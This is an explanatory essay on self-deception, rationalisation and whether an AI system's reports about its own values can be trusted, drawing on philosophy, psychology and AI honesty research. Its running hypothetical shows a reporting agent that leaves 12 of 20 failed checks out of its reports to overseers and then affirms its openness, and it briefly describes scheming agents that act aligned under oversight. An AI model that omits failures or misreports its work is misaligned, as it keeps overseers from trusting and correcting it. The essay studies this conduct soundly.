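# Self-deception, rationalisation and honest self-report about one's own values

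## Lying, being mistaken and being honest about one's own values

Self-deception is acquiring or keeping a belief against strong evidence because one is motivated to hold it. Rationalisation, which is related, is producing reasons to justify a choice that those reasons did not cause. Philosophers and psychologists have long studied both in people, and AI safety researchers have a related worry about whether to believe an AI system's account of its own values. An agent's overseers (the people who set its task, judge its conduct and can correct it) would like to be able to ask it what it cares about. It may answer falsely because it is lying, or because it has judged itself too kindly and believes what it says. It may also use words so loose that the answer is hard to call false.

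An invented case helps to distinguish lying, being mistaken and being honest about one's own values. An agent runs checks on pieces of work and writes reports for its overseers. In 100 jobs, 20 checks failed. The agent reported 8 of the failures and left out the other 12. The overseers, who have not noticed the omissions, ask it, "Do you share our commitment to openness about problems?" It answers "Yes". At least four kinds of agent could have given that answer.

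1. The lying agent knows that the answer is false. It left the failures out to make its work look better, remembers doing so, and says "Yes" to stop the overseers from looking.
2. The uninformed agent has never had the evidence. It keeps no memory from one job to the next, so it has never seen its omissions side by side, and when the question comes it has only its instructions to go by, which tell it to report problems.
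3. The self-excusing agent had the evidence and explained it away. It has the full log. For each omission it found a reason (this check was unreliable, that fault was trivial, the overseers were busy that week), and it concluded that it is open about every problem that matters. It believes its answer.
4. The vague agent means something very weak by "openness", namely that it would not deny a failure if someone asked about that very failure. In that sense its answer may well be true.

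The agent could be a person, such as a junior auditor, or a language model, which is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next and writes by making such predictions repeatedly. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a narrower set of examples or rewards. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, a person or program scores it, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Many models also write out some reasoning before they answer, called their chain of thought, which may or may not show what produced the answer. None of this guarantees that a model's descriptions of itself match its work. A developer might fine-tune a model on examples that praise openness and then, without meaning any harm, reward it for reports that look clean.

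### Belief, assertion and lying

Whether an agent lies depends on what it believes, and what a machine believes is contentious. Philosophers mostly treat a belief as an attitude towards the truth of a proposition. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that some theories explain this attitude as an internal representation and others as a disposition to behave in certain ways. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) take no firm side in *Truthful AI*, but they expect a good method to ascribe beliefs that predict what a system does where it acts competently and that correspond naturally to the computations behind its behaviour.

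In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured a language model's belief by the answer it gives when nothing presses it to answer otherwise, provided that its answers to related questions agree. They then raised the same fact in a prompt that gave the model a reason to misstate it, and counted a lie wherever the statement contradicted the belief. Ten models from 2024 and early 2025 lied on between 26.6% and 63% of the examples. Such a test would probably catch the lying agent, if that agent answers truthfully when the question looks harmless. It would not catch the self-excusing agent, which gives the same answer with or without pressure. The benchmark also covers only explicit falsehoods about verifiable facts, so it would not count the 12 omissions or a debatable word like "openness".

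To assert something is to claim that it is so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion*, assertion is open and explicit, unlike what a speaker merely implies or takes for granted. The agent's "Yes" asserts that it shares the overseers' commitment. It also takes for granted, as "No" would have, that the overseers have such a commitment. A reader who finds no failure mentioned in one of the reports concludes that there was none, because writers normally give as much information as the occasion requires. The philosopher H. Paul Grice called a conclusion that a speaker conveys in this way, without asserting it, a conversational implicature.

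On the traditional definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out, a liar makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. The statement need not actually be false. In a story by Sartre, a prisoner tries to mislead his guards by telling them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. The comrade happens to be there, but the prisoner has still lied. A speaker who makes a false statement but believes it is not lying, so the uninformed and self-excusing agents are not liars, while the lying agent meets all four conditions.

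Omissions are not lies on this definition, since an agent that leaves something out makes no statement. The exception is silence with an agreed meaning. In a Californian case of 1987, the court took a prospective juror's failure to raise his hand as a negative answer, which made him guilty of perjury. If the agent's report form had a rule that a blank means "no failures", every knowing omission would be an untruthful statement.

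Philosophers disagree about whether lying requires an intention to deceive. In Thomas Carson's counterexample, a student who cheated tells a dean that he did not. He believes the dean knows he cheated, but denies it because the dean punishes only those who confess. Carson calls this a lie, although the student is not trying to deceive anyone. His critics reply that a speaker who does not expect to be believed cannot be vouching for what he says. Both sides agree that a liar does not believe his own statement, which is the requirement that matters for the reporting agent. There is less agreement about how strongly he must disbelieve it. For Carson, it is enough that the speaker thinks the statement is probably false. Shiffrin holds that people also lie when they are agnostic about a claim but assert it without qualification. The uninformed agent therefore avoids any charge of lying only if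 it believes its answer. If it knew that it had no idea, a flat "Yes" would be a lie on Shiffrin's view.

Under a stricter rule, the knowledge norm, one should assert only what one knows. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* cites as evidence that hearers may ask a speaker how she knows what she has asserted, and that a speaker who falls back on "I think so" is making a weaker claim. Nobody can know a falsehood, so even a sincere "Yes" breaks this rule if it is false.

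### Misleading and deceiving

A person can mislead someone by saying something true. In a common example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week, and she replies that he has been ill with mononucleosis for a fortnight. This is true, but she also went out with him the night before. Many philosophers use "mislead" for causing a false belief, whether or not on purpose, and "deceive" only for doing so intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Unlike lying, deceiving therefore requires that someone come to hold the false belief.

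Someone can deceive without making a statement. In a passage reproduced in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, Ellin says that deliberately withholding information is deception if it leads someone to a false conclusion. By that standard the lying agent's omissions were deceptions, though not lies. Ellin, Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan also allow that deception can be inadvertent. On their usage the self-excusing agent deceives its overseers, while on the narrower usage it misleads them. The choice of word makes little difference to the overseers, who believe that failures reach them when 12 of the 20 did not.

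AI researchers have an even narrower notion for the worst case. Apollo Research's *Understanding strategic deception and deceptive alignment* (2023) uses the term strategic deception only for systematic attempts to make someone else believe a falsehood in order to achieve some further end. This definition excludes a compulsive liar who tells different people unconnected lies, and a language model that flatters its users only because its training text was full of flattery. The lying agent is strategic if it says "Yes" to avoid correction. If it acts aligned under oversight in order to gain power later, it is a scheming agent.

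### Honest, truthful and undeluded

Evans and colleagues separate three properties that ordinary talk of honesty runs together. Each is a rule about every statement S:

- honest: if the system states S, it believes S;
- truthful: if the system states S, S is true;
- undeluded: if the system believes S, S is true.

A system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful, because it states only what it believes and believes only what is true. So when an honest system states a falsehood, its beliefs are wrong. The lying agent is dishonest, though it may have no false beliefs about its record. The self-excusing agent is honest but mistaken, and its overseers are as badly informed as if it had lied. Greater knowledge does not make a system more honest either. Across 27 language models, Ren and colleagues found that those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation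 of 0.87) but were, if anything, less honest (−0.60).

This is why Evans and colleagues would not rely on a rule of honesty alone. Suppose a developer penalises a system for contradicting its beliefs, but a certain false statement still earns it a reward. The system can avoid the penalty and keep the reward by coming to believe the falsehood, which they call strategic delusion. Training might produce this by accident, or a developer might induce it on purpose. They therefore define an AI "lie" without reference to belief, as a false statement strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no selection for truth. One could test the self-excusing agent by altering its log. If it would have said "Yes" whether it had left out none of the failures or all 20, its answer depends on its interest and not on the facts. They see weak versions of this in people with self-serving biases,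 and do not want to call every such case lying.

The three properties do not separate the self-excusing agent from the uninformed one, since both are honest and deluded. Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference with two football referees. One relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time, and repeats a call of theirs that happens to be wrong. The other has linesmen who are always right, but he is convinced that someone has bribed them, so he discounts their report and disallows a good goal. Both referees are honest. Nobody in the first referee's position could have done better, but the second had all the information he needed.

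Their formal definition shows how this can happen. An answer is honest if it is the most probable one given what the agent observes and its own model of the world, however bad that model is. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an agent committed to openness leaves out one failure in ten, an uncommitted agent leaves out six in ten, and the omissions are independent. Then 12 omissions in 20 failures are about 3.3 million times more likely to come from the uncommitted agent. An agent that began 90% sure of its own openness ought to give up the belief. But if it decides that each omission had some special cause unconnected with openness, the log is equally likely under either hypothesis and the agent stays 90% sure. Under the definition, it is still honest when it says it is committed to openness.

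The self-excusing agent's statement is what Evans and colleagues call a negligent falsehood, meaning a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false, where the system could feasibly have recognised this. The uninformed agent's "Yes" is not negligent in this sense, because the test depends on the information a system had, not on why it made the statement. Whether the self-excusing agent's motive makes it dishonest in some fuller sense is a separate dispute.

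### Professed and operative values

An agent's professed values are what it says it cares about, while its operative values are what its choices promote across situations. The reporting agent professes openness, but its omissions may promote something else, such as the appearance of competent work. One would have to look at which failures it left out to know whether they do. Apollo Research similarly treats a model's real goals as the high-level ones that stay stable across contexts, not whatever a particular prompt sets it to do. Apollo also allows that a model may have no single coherent goal, only preferences that different contexts bring out.

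Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* quotes Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as writing that people need to be able to trust what AIs tell them "both about themselves and about the world". The first is harder to achieve. Whether check number 47 failed is a single event with a record, but whether the agent shares a commitment to openness depends on a pattern over many choices, including ones it has not yet faced, where reporting a failure might have worse consequences for it. An honest agent could remember all 100 jobs perfectly and still be unsure. A yes-or-no question hides this doubt, because if honesty means giving one's best guess, an agent that is 51% sure of its own openness answers "Yes" as honestly as one that is certain.

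Skill at judging the world may also not carry over to judging one's own values. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a capable enough agent with enough evidence gives honest answers that are also true. But the proof concerns the agent's model of the events around it, which don't include its own decisions. It also assumes that the agent and the questioner understand the question in the same way, which isn't true of the vague agent.

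The overseers are in a poor position to help because they observe the agent's conduct and not its values, so their feedback on its answer rests on their guesses about those values. Friedl and colleagues show that if those guesses are wrong in ways a capable agent can learn to predict, rewarding the agent based on them teaches it to say what the overseers would believe.

It is also somewhat unclear whether "I share your commitment" is a report on the agent's past conduct or something closer to a promise. An agent that sincerely means to disclose every failure from now on makes that promise in good faith, whatever is in the log, and may not notice that the overseers wanted a report on the past.

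The agent also has a stake in the verdict. It can be fairly impartial about check number 47, but when it asks whether its 12 omissions had good excuses, it is judging its own conduct and would much prefer one of the two possible findings.

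## What self-deception is and how it is possible

The self-excusing agent would like to find that it is open about problems, and after looking through its log, it concludes that it is. Most people would say that it is deceiving itself. Taken literally, this is strange, because a deceiver normally knows something that the victim does not, and here the two are the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) reports that philosophers dispute nearly everything about the subject, including which cases are typical. Its minimal description of self-deception is a motivated false belief, held against the evidence by someone who may behave as though partly aware of the truth.

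### The static and dynamic paradoxes

Let p be the false claim, here "I am open about problems". In a standard case of one person deceiving another, A knows or correctly believes that p is false and intentionally gets B to believe p. *Self-Deception Unmasked* (Mele, 2000) shows how two puzzles arise if A and B are the same person.

The static paradox is about the self-deceiver's state of mind. As the deceiver she believes not-p and as the victim she believes p, so she must believe both. Many philosophers think this is impossible, at least in full awareness. Baghramian and Nicholson, in *The Puzzle of Self-Deception*, distinguish a worse version of the puzzle from a milder one. It is a contradiction to say that someone both believes p and does not believe p, whereas someone who believes p and also believes not-p is only very irrational, and she may never combine the two into the belief "p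 and not-p".

The dynamic paradox is about how a person becomes self-deceived. If she intends to deceive herself, she will normally know about the plan, and a trick rarely works on someone who knows about it. But if she has no plan, it is unclear why her mistakes should all favour the conclusion she wants.

A few philosophers conclude that self-deception is impossible. Mary Haight suggests that supposed self-deceivers are really deceiving other people, which would make the self-excusing agent a kind of lying agent. Most philosophers think self-deception is too common to deny, so they try to resolve the paradoxes. Intentionalists hold that self-deceivers intend to deceive themselves, and try to explain how they could fail to notice that intention. Revisionists drop the intention, the pair of contradictory beliefs, or both from their account of self-deception.

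### Intentionalism

Mele discusses Donald Davidson's example of Carlos, who is about to take a driving test he has already failed twice. His instructor has been discouraging, though Carlos knows the examiner and has faith in his own charm. The thought of failing again is painful, so he reasons, in effect, that it is better to avoid pain and therefore better to believe that he will pass, and he acts to promote that belief. On Davidson's account, Carlos's recognition that he will probably fail has to cause the belief that he will pass and then persist alongside it. This is possible because a boundary in his mind separates the two. The boundary also shields the comforting belief from the rule that one should believe whatever one's total evidence best supports.

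David Pears divided the mind more deeply, describing a subsystem that forms around the wish for the irrational belief and is organised like a person. The main system would not adopt the belief if it noticed how irrational that would be, so the subsystem stops it from noticing.

Critics reply that this replaces self-deception with ordinary deception between two smaller agents. Sissela Bok added that parts enough like people to deceive each other may also be able to deceive themselves, in which case each needs parts of its own. Van Leeuwen (2013), in *Self-Deception*, says a deceiving part would need the goal of deceiving, a belief in the truth, a way of passing information to the main system, and knowledge of what the main system already knows. This is a lot to assume in order to explain Carlos's hope. The objection is stronger against Pears than against Davidson if Davidson needs only a barrier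 between attitudes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says. Van Leeuwen, however, reads Davidson as also holding that one part of the mind deceives another. Intentionalists answer that self-deception should need only what William Talbott calls "innocent" divisions, which we must accept anyway to explain behaviour unrelated to self-deception. Some psychologists also report that people can pursue goals flexibly without being aware of them, although philosophers disagree about whether those findings apply to self-deception.

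Other intentionalists describe self-deception as a process that takes place over time. Mele imagines Ike, a forgetful prankster who writes in his diary that he was brilliant in class today. Ike knows this is false but counts on forgetting that. Weeks later he reads the entry and believes it. He never holds both beliefs at once, and the plan works because he has lost sight of it. José Bermúdez argues that it is quite normal to lose touch with a long-range intention while still carrying it out. Mele accepts that Ike intentionally deceives himself, but thinks the case has little in common with that of a mother who has no such plan and cannot see that her son uses drugs. Self-deception also often seems to happen at once, leaving no time to forget anything.

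Talbott and Bermúdez also drop the requirement that the self-deceiver hold contradictory beliefs. On their view, she must intend to acquire the belief that p, and would not have acquired it without that intention, but she need not believe not-p. She may just think her evidence is too weak to settle the matter. This removes the static paradox without splitting the mind into agents. The dynamic paradox remains, and the usual answer is that the intention is unconscious.

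### Mele's conditions

Mele's account is the best-known revisionist one. He denies that deceiving someone requires either knowledge or intention. "Unless I am deceived, I left my keys in my car" just means "unless I am mistaken". He once told his daughter that her schoolbooks were on his desk, where he mistakenly thought they were, and in one standard sense of the word he deceived her. An innocent slip of this kind is not self-deception, however, even when the person misled is oneself. What has to be added is a motive. Mele (2012), in *When Are We Self-Deceived?*, restates four conditions from his book that are together sufficient for a person, S, to enter self-deception in acquiring a belief that p:

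1. The belief is false.
2. S treats data that bear on p, or at least seem to, in a motivationally biased way.
3. This biased treatment causes S to acquire the belief, and does so in a non-deviant way.
4. The data that S has at the time support not-p better than they support p.

Condition 1 follows from the meaning of "deceived": nobody is deceived in believing something true, however badly she reasoned. Condition 3 excludes cases where bias causes a false belief by accident. Suppose a man's biased reading of a letter annoyed a colleague so much that she lied to him about its contents. His bias would have caused his false belief, but only by provoking her lie. Mele does not think that condition 4 is necessary, because a person can also deceive himself by keeping the contrary evidence from ever reaching him.

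He describes several ways in which a desire can bias how people treat data, for example by leading them to misread it. People may discount evidence against what they want to believe. Rex, whose article a journal has just rejected, decides that the referees misunderstood two complex points. When he rereads their comments more impartially a few days later, he sees that they were right. People may also count such evidence in favour of the belief. Sid, who is in love with his classmate Roz, thinks she is playing hard to get, so he takes it as a sign of her love that she turns down his invitations and reminds him that she has a boyfriend.

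Attention can also be selective. Beth is twelve, and her father has recently died. She likes to look at photographs of herself with him and avoids those of him with her brothers. He preferred her brothers' company, but she comes to believe that she was his favourite. Lastly, people can gather evidence selectively. Betty works for a politician she admires and has heard that he is sexist. She searches his voting record for evidence that he is not and asks colleagues in her own campaign office, so she misses stronger evidence that was easier to find.

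None of these people first believes the truth and then tries to stop believing it. Beth intentionally chooses which photographs to look at, but she is trying to comfort herself, not to change her beliefs. Mele compares her to a man in an unfamiliar kitchen who flips a switch to turn on a light and accidentally starts the waste disposal.

Two further mechanisms in Van Leeuwen's account closely fit the reporting agent. In one, a person treats unwelcome evidence as an exception. Bob gets drunk most nights, but he treats the sober nights as the pattern and the drunken ones as exceptions, and concludes that he is not a drunk. The self-excusing agent does the same if it treats the 8 failures it reported as typical and the 12 it left out as special cases. In the other, a person adjusts a definition to fit the facts, as when someone who does badly in a history test decides that being erudite does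 not require knowing much history.

To explain why a desire would have these effects if nobody is directing them, Mele draws on a theory of everyday hypothesis testing on which people try to avoid the errors that would be worst for them. This affects how confident they must be that a hypothesis is true before accepting it, and how confident they must be that it is false before rejecting it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the agent needs to be only 60% confident to conclude that it is open, but 95% confident to conclude that it is not. It will then keep examining its log while its confidence in its openness is between 5% and 60%, and will stop as soon as a few good excuses lift it above 60%. The agent need not believe that this is a good way to reach a comfortable verdict, because fear of the worse error is enough to determine what it looks for and when it stops looking.

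Mele also argues from how common such beliefs are. In a survey of a million American high-school seniors, 25% placed themselves in the top 1% for getting along with others. If Davidson or Pears were right about typical cases, a huge number of teenagers would presumably be manipulating their own beliefs on purpose. This is a good argument if the survey shows self-deception, but it is weaker if many of these students merely have what Van Leeuwen calls a self-inflation bias, a general tendency, not driven by any particular desire, to think too well of oneself.

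### Objections to the deflationary account

Robert Audi and others complain that Mele leaves out the tension in self-deception. Self-deceivers often behave as though they knew the truth, which is hard to explain if they have never believed it. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-deception* (1998), which Mele wrote, answers with the case of Edna. She believes that her husband is faithful despite strong evidence that he is not, but she has become cool towards him and keeps asking where he has been. She need not know about the affair to behave like this. Suspecting one is enough, and a person can coherently believe something while thinking that they may well be wrong.

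Another objection is that self-deceivers must be wrong about themselves. Richard Holton imagines someone who freely admits that she ignores certain data because they would undermine a belief she cherishes. He would call her wilfully ignorant, not self-deceived. Dion Scott-Kakures describes a hungry cat that mistakes some noise for the sound of food being shaken into its bowl. If the cat has beliefs at all, a desire has biased one of them, but few people would call it self-deceived. Scott-Kakures concludes that self-deceivers reason reflectively and wrongly suppose that they are following the evidence.

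Mele has responded by adding two conditions to his list:

5. S consciously believes at the time that there is a significant chance that not-p.
6. S's belief is a product of reflective, critical reasoning, and S is wrong to regard that reasoning as properly directed.

He doesn't think the tension in condition 5 is necessary. In his view, Rex is self-deceived even if Rex never doubts the referees. More of his critics should accept the longer list of conditions as sufficient.

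Bermúdez raised the selectivity problem, which is that people often badly want something to be true without coming to believe it, so desire alone cannot explain self-deception. Mele answers that the consequences of being wrong vary. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Josh loves a certain chocolate and would hate to learn that its maker exploits farmers, so it takes a lot to convince him. If he worked for a fair-trade organisation, he would want the chocolate to be untainted just as much, but he would take contrary evidence more seriously because being wrong would damage his credibility. Bermúdez replies that people may not adopt a comfortable belief even when the consequences of error favour it. This is true, but intentionalists have the same problem, since they cannot say why people form the intention to deceive themselves in some cases and not in others.

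More recently, Krstić (2025) objected in *A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception* that Mele's self-deceivers are just mistaken. The paper borrows J. L. Austin's distinction between mistakes and accidents. If I shoot your donkey because I think it is mine, that is a mistake, but if my donkey moves as I fire and I hit yours, that is an accident. Sid's belief about Roz is not an accident, because his bias produced it, but he did arrive at it by mistake, and we do not ordinarily call it deception when someone misleads by mistake.

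Krstić proposes that behaviour is deceptive when its function is to mislead, whether or not anyone intends it to. His example is women in Renaissance Venice who used belladonna to widen their pupils so that they would look more beautiful. According to Krstić, wide pupils have this effect because they give a false impression of sexual interest, which the women could not have known. On his analysis, self-deception is behaviour that (1) results from a desire, emotion or interest, or from a non-conscious strategy, (2) has the function of misleading in that context, and (3) for that reason misleads the person herself. A man who blames his boss for his own failures may notice that this makes him feel better without noticing that it does so by misleading him. For Krstić, a behaviour's function is whatever natural selection, or some comparable process, recently selected it for. His view is therefore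 harder to apply than Mele's, because one has to know a habit's history to tell whether it is self-deceptive.

### Avowal without belief

Mele's account does not require the self-deceiver to believe the truth, not-p. On Audi's account, she unconsciously knows that truth but does not believe the falsehood, p. Instead, she sincerely avows p, meaning that she affirms it, or is disposed to, without the full range of behaviour that we expect from someone who believes it. Since she holds only one of the two beliefs, the static paradox does not arise.

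Amélie Rorty's case of Dr Androvna shows why this is attractive. Androvna is a cancer specialist who says she does not have cancer, yet she draws up a detailed will and writes unusually effusive letters, as if she were about to go away. Audi would say she knows she is ill, while Mele would say she believes she is well but thinks there is a significant chance that she is not.

Other philosophers replace avowal with something else. Eric Funkhouser holds that the self-deceiver falsely believes that she believes p. Tamar Gendler thinks the self-deceiver is pretending, and that the pretence can come to guide her actions much as a belief would, though it is not based on the evidence. On a related proposal, the self-deceiver has both beliefs, but her confidence in each can rise and fall. A husband who finds signs of an affair may lose nearly all confidence in his wife, realise how much he wants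 her to be faithful, turn to evidence of her love, and end up more confident than he should be.

The main objection to Audi is that self-deceivers also act on what they say. Van Leeuwen describes a businesswoman whose company is failing and who takes out a loan because she expects profits soon. It is hard to see why she would do this if she were only disposed to say that profits were coming. Mele and others add that someone who knows the truth and merely says otherwise has not been deceived. Audi's best reply is that the businesswoman also avoids her accountant, and it is hard to explain how she knows whom to avoid if she has no idea that the business is in trouble. Gendler can also account for the loan, because she allows pretences to guide action, but the more a pretence works like a belief, the less reason there is to deny that it is one. Both sides may be right about different people,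 and Androvna and Rex may not be in the same condition.

### Wishful thinking, ignorance and twisted cases

A wishful thinker also believes something because she wants it to be true, but she lacks strong evidence against it. For example, an agent that has not yet done its first job is a wishful thinker if it is sure it will always be open because it wants to be. If it still believes this after reading a log with 12 omissions, it may be self-deceived. Intentionalists instead say the difference is that self-deceivers intend to acquire their belief.

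The uninformed agent is ignorant, and has done nothing to avoid the evidence. An agent that could open its log but never does, in case it finds something unpleasant, is harder to classify. Van Leeuwen calls this wilful ignorance and distinguishes it from self-deception, because the agent has no evidence yet that its belief is false. Mele would probably call the agent self-deceived if it looked for flattering evidence instead, as Betty did.

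In twisted self-deception, someone believes something they want to be false. The usual example is a jealous husband who decides on thin evidence that his wife is having an affair. Intentionalists have trouble explaining why anyone would intend to acquire such a belief. Mele can avoid this trouble by appealing again to how much a person dreads each possible error. If the husband dreads being fooled more than he dreads being unjust, he will need little evidence to believe in the affair and a great deal to believe in his wife's innocence. A reporting agent could be twisted in this way too. If its overriding aim were to avoid overrating itself, it might leave out one trivial failure in 20 and tell its overseers that it had no commitment to openness. That would misinform them, just as a self-flattering agent's report would.

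### The reporting agent under each account

The accounts require quite different things of the self-excusing agent.

| Account | Must it have believed that it was not open? | Must it intend to deceive itself? | Must its mind be divided? | When is it self-deceived? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Yes, or at least that the evidence pointed that way | Yes | Yes, by a boundary between attitudes | If seeing what the log showed led it to produce the excuses |
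| Pears | Some part of it must see the danger to the belief it wants | Yes, in a subsystem | Yes, into separate agents | If one part kept the rest from seeing that the excuses were bad |
| Deception over time | Usually, at the start | Yes, at the start | No | If it set out to believe in its openness and then lost sight of the plan |
| Mele | No | No | No | If its wish for a good verdict biased its reading of the log |
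| Krstić | No | No, though it may | No | If the function of its excuses is to mislead |
| Audi | Yes, and it still does, unconsciously | No | Not into agents, but it must know something of which it is unaware | If it knows about its record and sincerely avows the opposite |

As the example stands, the agent fits Mele's account best. If its wish for a good verdict made the excuses seem convincing, conditions 1 to 4 hold. Condition 6 also holds, because the agent reasoned about the omissions and thought it was following the evidence. Condition 5 depends on how sure the agent is of its openness. If it is 90% sure, it allows a one-in-ten chance that it is wrong, which one could reasonably call significant.

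To apply Davidson's or Audi's account, we would need to know more about the agent. Suppose it reads every entry in the log but always stops before the page that counts the omissions. Audi could take this as a sign that the agent knows what the count will show, while Mele could say that it only suspects. The difference affects whether the agent is honest in Evans and colleagues' sense. On Mele's account, the self-excusing agent believes its "Yes" and so is honest, but on Audi's it does not believe it and is dishonest without being aware of it. Calling the agent honest but mistaken therefore assumes that it really believes its "Yes".

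The uninformed agent can even become a self-deceiver if the deception is spread over time. Suppose that after an early job, which it would soon forget, the agent wrote "I report every failure" in its standing notes, knowing this was false and expecting to believe it later. It would then be in Ike's position, if the agent that reads the note is the same one that wrote it. An overseer who examined only the later job would find an innocent agent relying on its notes.

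The vague agent is not self-deceived on Mele's account if its answer is true given what it means by "openness", because condition 1 requires a false belief. It could still be self-deceived on Krstić's account, which requires only that a person be misled about the subject. That can happen even if the sentence she believes is true.

### Agents whose beliefs and desires are in dispute

All of these accounts rely on beliefs, desires or something close to them, and it is controversial whether a language model has either. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) criticises arguments meant to debunk the idea that language models have minds. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin, 2026) explains why the answer depends on one's theory of belief. On Daniel Dennett's view, roughly, a system has beliefs and desires if we can usefully explain its behaviour by attributing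 them to it. Many language models would pass this test. Jerry Fodor and other realists also require the right kind of internal structure, so on their view a system could behave as if it had beliefs without having any.

According to some realist theories, a state is a belief only if evidence against it produces an unpleasant state that the believer is motivated to escape. Shevlin thinks language models are unlikely to meet that requirement. If he is right, they also lack the motive for self-deception in Davidson's account, where Carlos changes his belief because the old one is painful. Shevlin suggests treating belief as varying by degree along several dimensions, such as how well a state responds to evidence, how freely it combines with other states in reasoning, and how much emotion it carries. A model's view of itself could then affect its reasoning as a belief does, but respond slowly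 to evidence and carry no emotion.

Thormann (2026) takes a similar approach to strategic deception by AI systems, defining it with generalised versions of belief and desire that he thinks are less controversial to attribute to such systems. One could try the same with self-deception, and Mele's four conditions look the easiest to translate. A belief would become a state that guides both what the system says about itself and what it does. A desire would become a stable tendency to steer towards some outcome, such as a good verdict on its own work. One could then ask whether the system accepts excuses for its own omissions that it would reject if the log belonged to someone else. Davidson's account is much harder to translate, because it also requires an internal state that registers the bad record and causes the flattering state. Condition 5 is also a problem, since it requires a conscious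 belief.

Even the simpler translation leaves a difficulty about motivation. People also have biases that no desire produces. For example, they overrate vivid information and look for evidence that confirms whatever hypothesis they are testing. A language model might excuse its omissions just because it learned from a lot of text in which people excuse theirs. On Mele's account, that model would be mistaken but not self-deceived, because its bias would have no motive. The case for a motive would be stronger if training had rewarded the model for reports that look clean, and it now tended to interpret its log in whatever way made its reports look clean. Whether that tendency is enough like a desire is part of the same dispute about machine minds.

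## Rationalisation and motivated reasoning in people and in language models

The self-excusing agent reached its verdict by reasoning that it had an excuse for each of its 12 omissions. Psychologists have argued about this kind of reasoning in people since the 1950s, and AI researchers now look for it in language models. It is hard to show that a wish influenced the reasoning, because a mistaken expectation or a habit can produce the same excuses.

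### Kunda's account of motivated reasoning

In the 1970s critics pointed out that the results of every experiment on motivated reasoning had another explanation. A student who blames a failed exam on unfair questions may be protecting his pride, but if he has passed every other exam, he may instead be drawing a sensible inference from his record. Some psychologists concluded that experiments could not show which explanation was right.

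*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) describes how a wish could affect reasoning. Kunda counts as a motive any wish, desire or preference about the outcome of a piece of reasoning, and leaves open how the mind represents it. Someone with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, whatever it is, while someone with a directional goal wants a particular answer. People with an accuracy goal tend to use the memories, beliefs and rules of inference that seem most appropriate to the problem, while people with a directional goal tend to use those that seem most likely to give the answer they want.

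To study accuracy goals, experimenters give participants more reason to avoid mistakes without making any one conclusion more attractive, for example by telling them that they will have to justify their judgements to other people. Participants who expect this rely less on first impressions, and less on ethnic stereotypes when they mark essays. The warning had no effect when it came after people had seen the evidence. Accuracy goals also fail when people have no better method, or have one but do not know that it is better. In one experiment, people who expected to justify themselves thought harder but did worse, because they let irrelevant details about a person make their predictions less extreme. Telling an agent to review its log carefully may therefore not be enough.

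According to Kunda, people with directional goals try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer of the conclusion they want, and they accept that conclusion only if they succeed. Someone who wants to believe that she will do well at university may remember more of her successes than her failures, and may work out a theory of why a personality like hers leads to good marks. She thinks she is being objective because she doesn't notice that she has searched only part of her memory or that she could have made a case for the opposite conclusion. If the evidence against her belief is strong enough, she gives it up. If the self-excusing agent reasons the same way, its verdict would depend on what is in its log. It can call one failed check unreliable, but it would have no defensible excuse if all 12 omissions concerned serious and undisputed faults.

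An experiment Kunda published in 1987 shows how to separate a wish from an expectation. Men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of coffee were less convinced than women who drank little, but coffee drinking made no such difference among men, for whom the article was not bad news. If heavy coffee drinkers were less convinced simply because they knew more reassuring facts about caffeine, the men should have shown the same pattern.

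### Moral hypocrisy and the coin

The psychologist C. Daniel Batson and his colleagues studied people who had a convenient way to justify a selfish choice. *In a very different voice* (1997) reports three small studies in which each of 80 female undergraduates had to divide two tasks, one with a reward and one that was dull, between herself and another participant, who did not actually exist. In the first study, nobody mentioned morality, and 16 of 20 participants gave themselves the better task, though only one said afterwards that this was the moral thing to do. In the second study, the experimenters suggested a fair method, such as flipping a coin. Ten of the 20 participants flipped the coin, and nine of them took the better task, as did nine of the ten who did not flip it.

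A fair coin gives nine or more wins in ten flips only about 1% of the time. If about five of the women won honestly, then about four of the five who lost must have taken the better task anyway, though we can't tell which four from the results. People who took the better task after flipping the coin also rated their action as more moral than did people who took it without flipping. In later studies, Batson and colleagues found no support for the explanation that this difference came from the honest winners, who had done nothing wrong, or for the idea that participants misreported the flip because social standards were not prominent enough.

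Batson, in *Moral masquerades*, distinguishes moral integrity, the goal of actually being moral, from moral hypocrisy, the goal of appearing moral while avoiding the sacrifices of being moral if possible. The person someone is trying to convince may be themselves. *Moral Hypocrisy* (1999) describes two ways people might manage this. They might misperceive what they did as moral, for example by flipping a coin and only then deciding what each side means. Or they might avoid comparing what they did with their standards.

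To test the first possibility, the experimenters labelled the coin clearly so that nobody could misread it. The assignments were still unfair. When the experimenters made participants more self-aware by having them face a mirror, the assignments became fair. This supports the second possibility, that participants could recognise their cheating but only when something drew their attention to it. A third study found an exception. When participants had not been reminded of moral standards before they acted, self-awareness led them to adjust their standards to fit their behaviour, and they acted less morally. An agent that reviews its log without first recalling what its overseers meant by openness might likewise adjust its standard of openness to fit what it did.

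These are small studies of students dividing minor tasks, and the participants could have deceived the experimenters without deceiving themselves. But that would not easily explain the mirror's effect, since the mirror gave participants no new information about the coin and did not make the experimenters more likely to catch them.

### False accounts of one's own reasons

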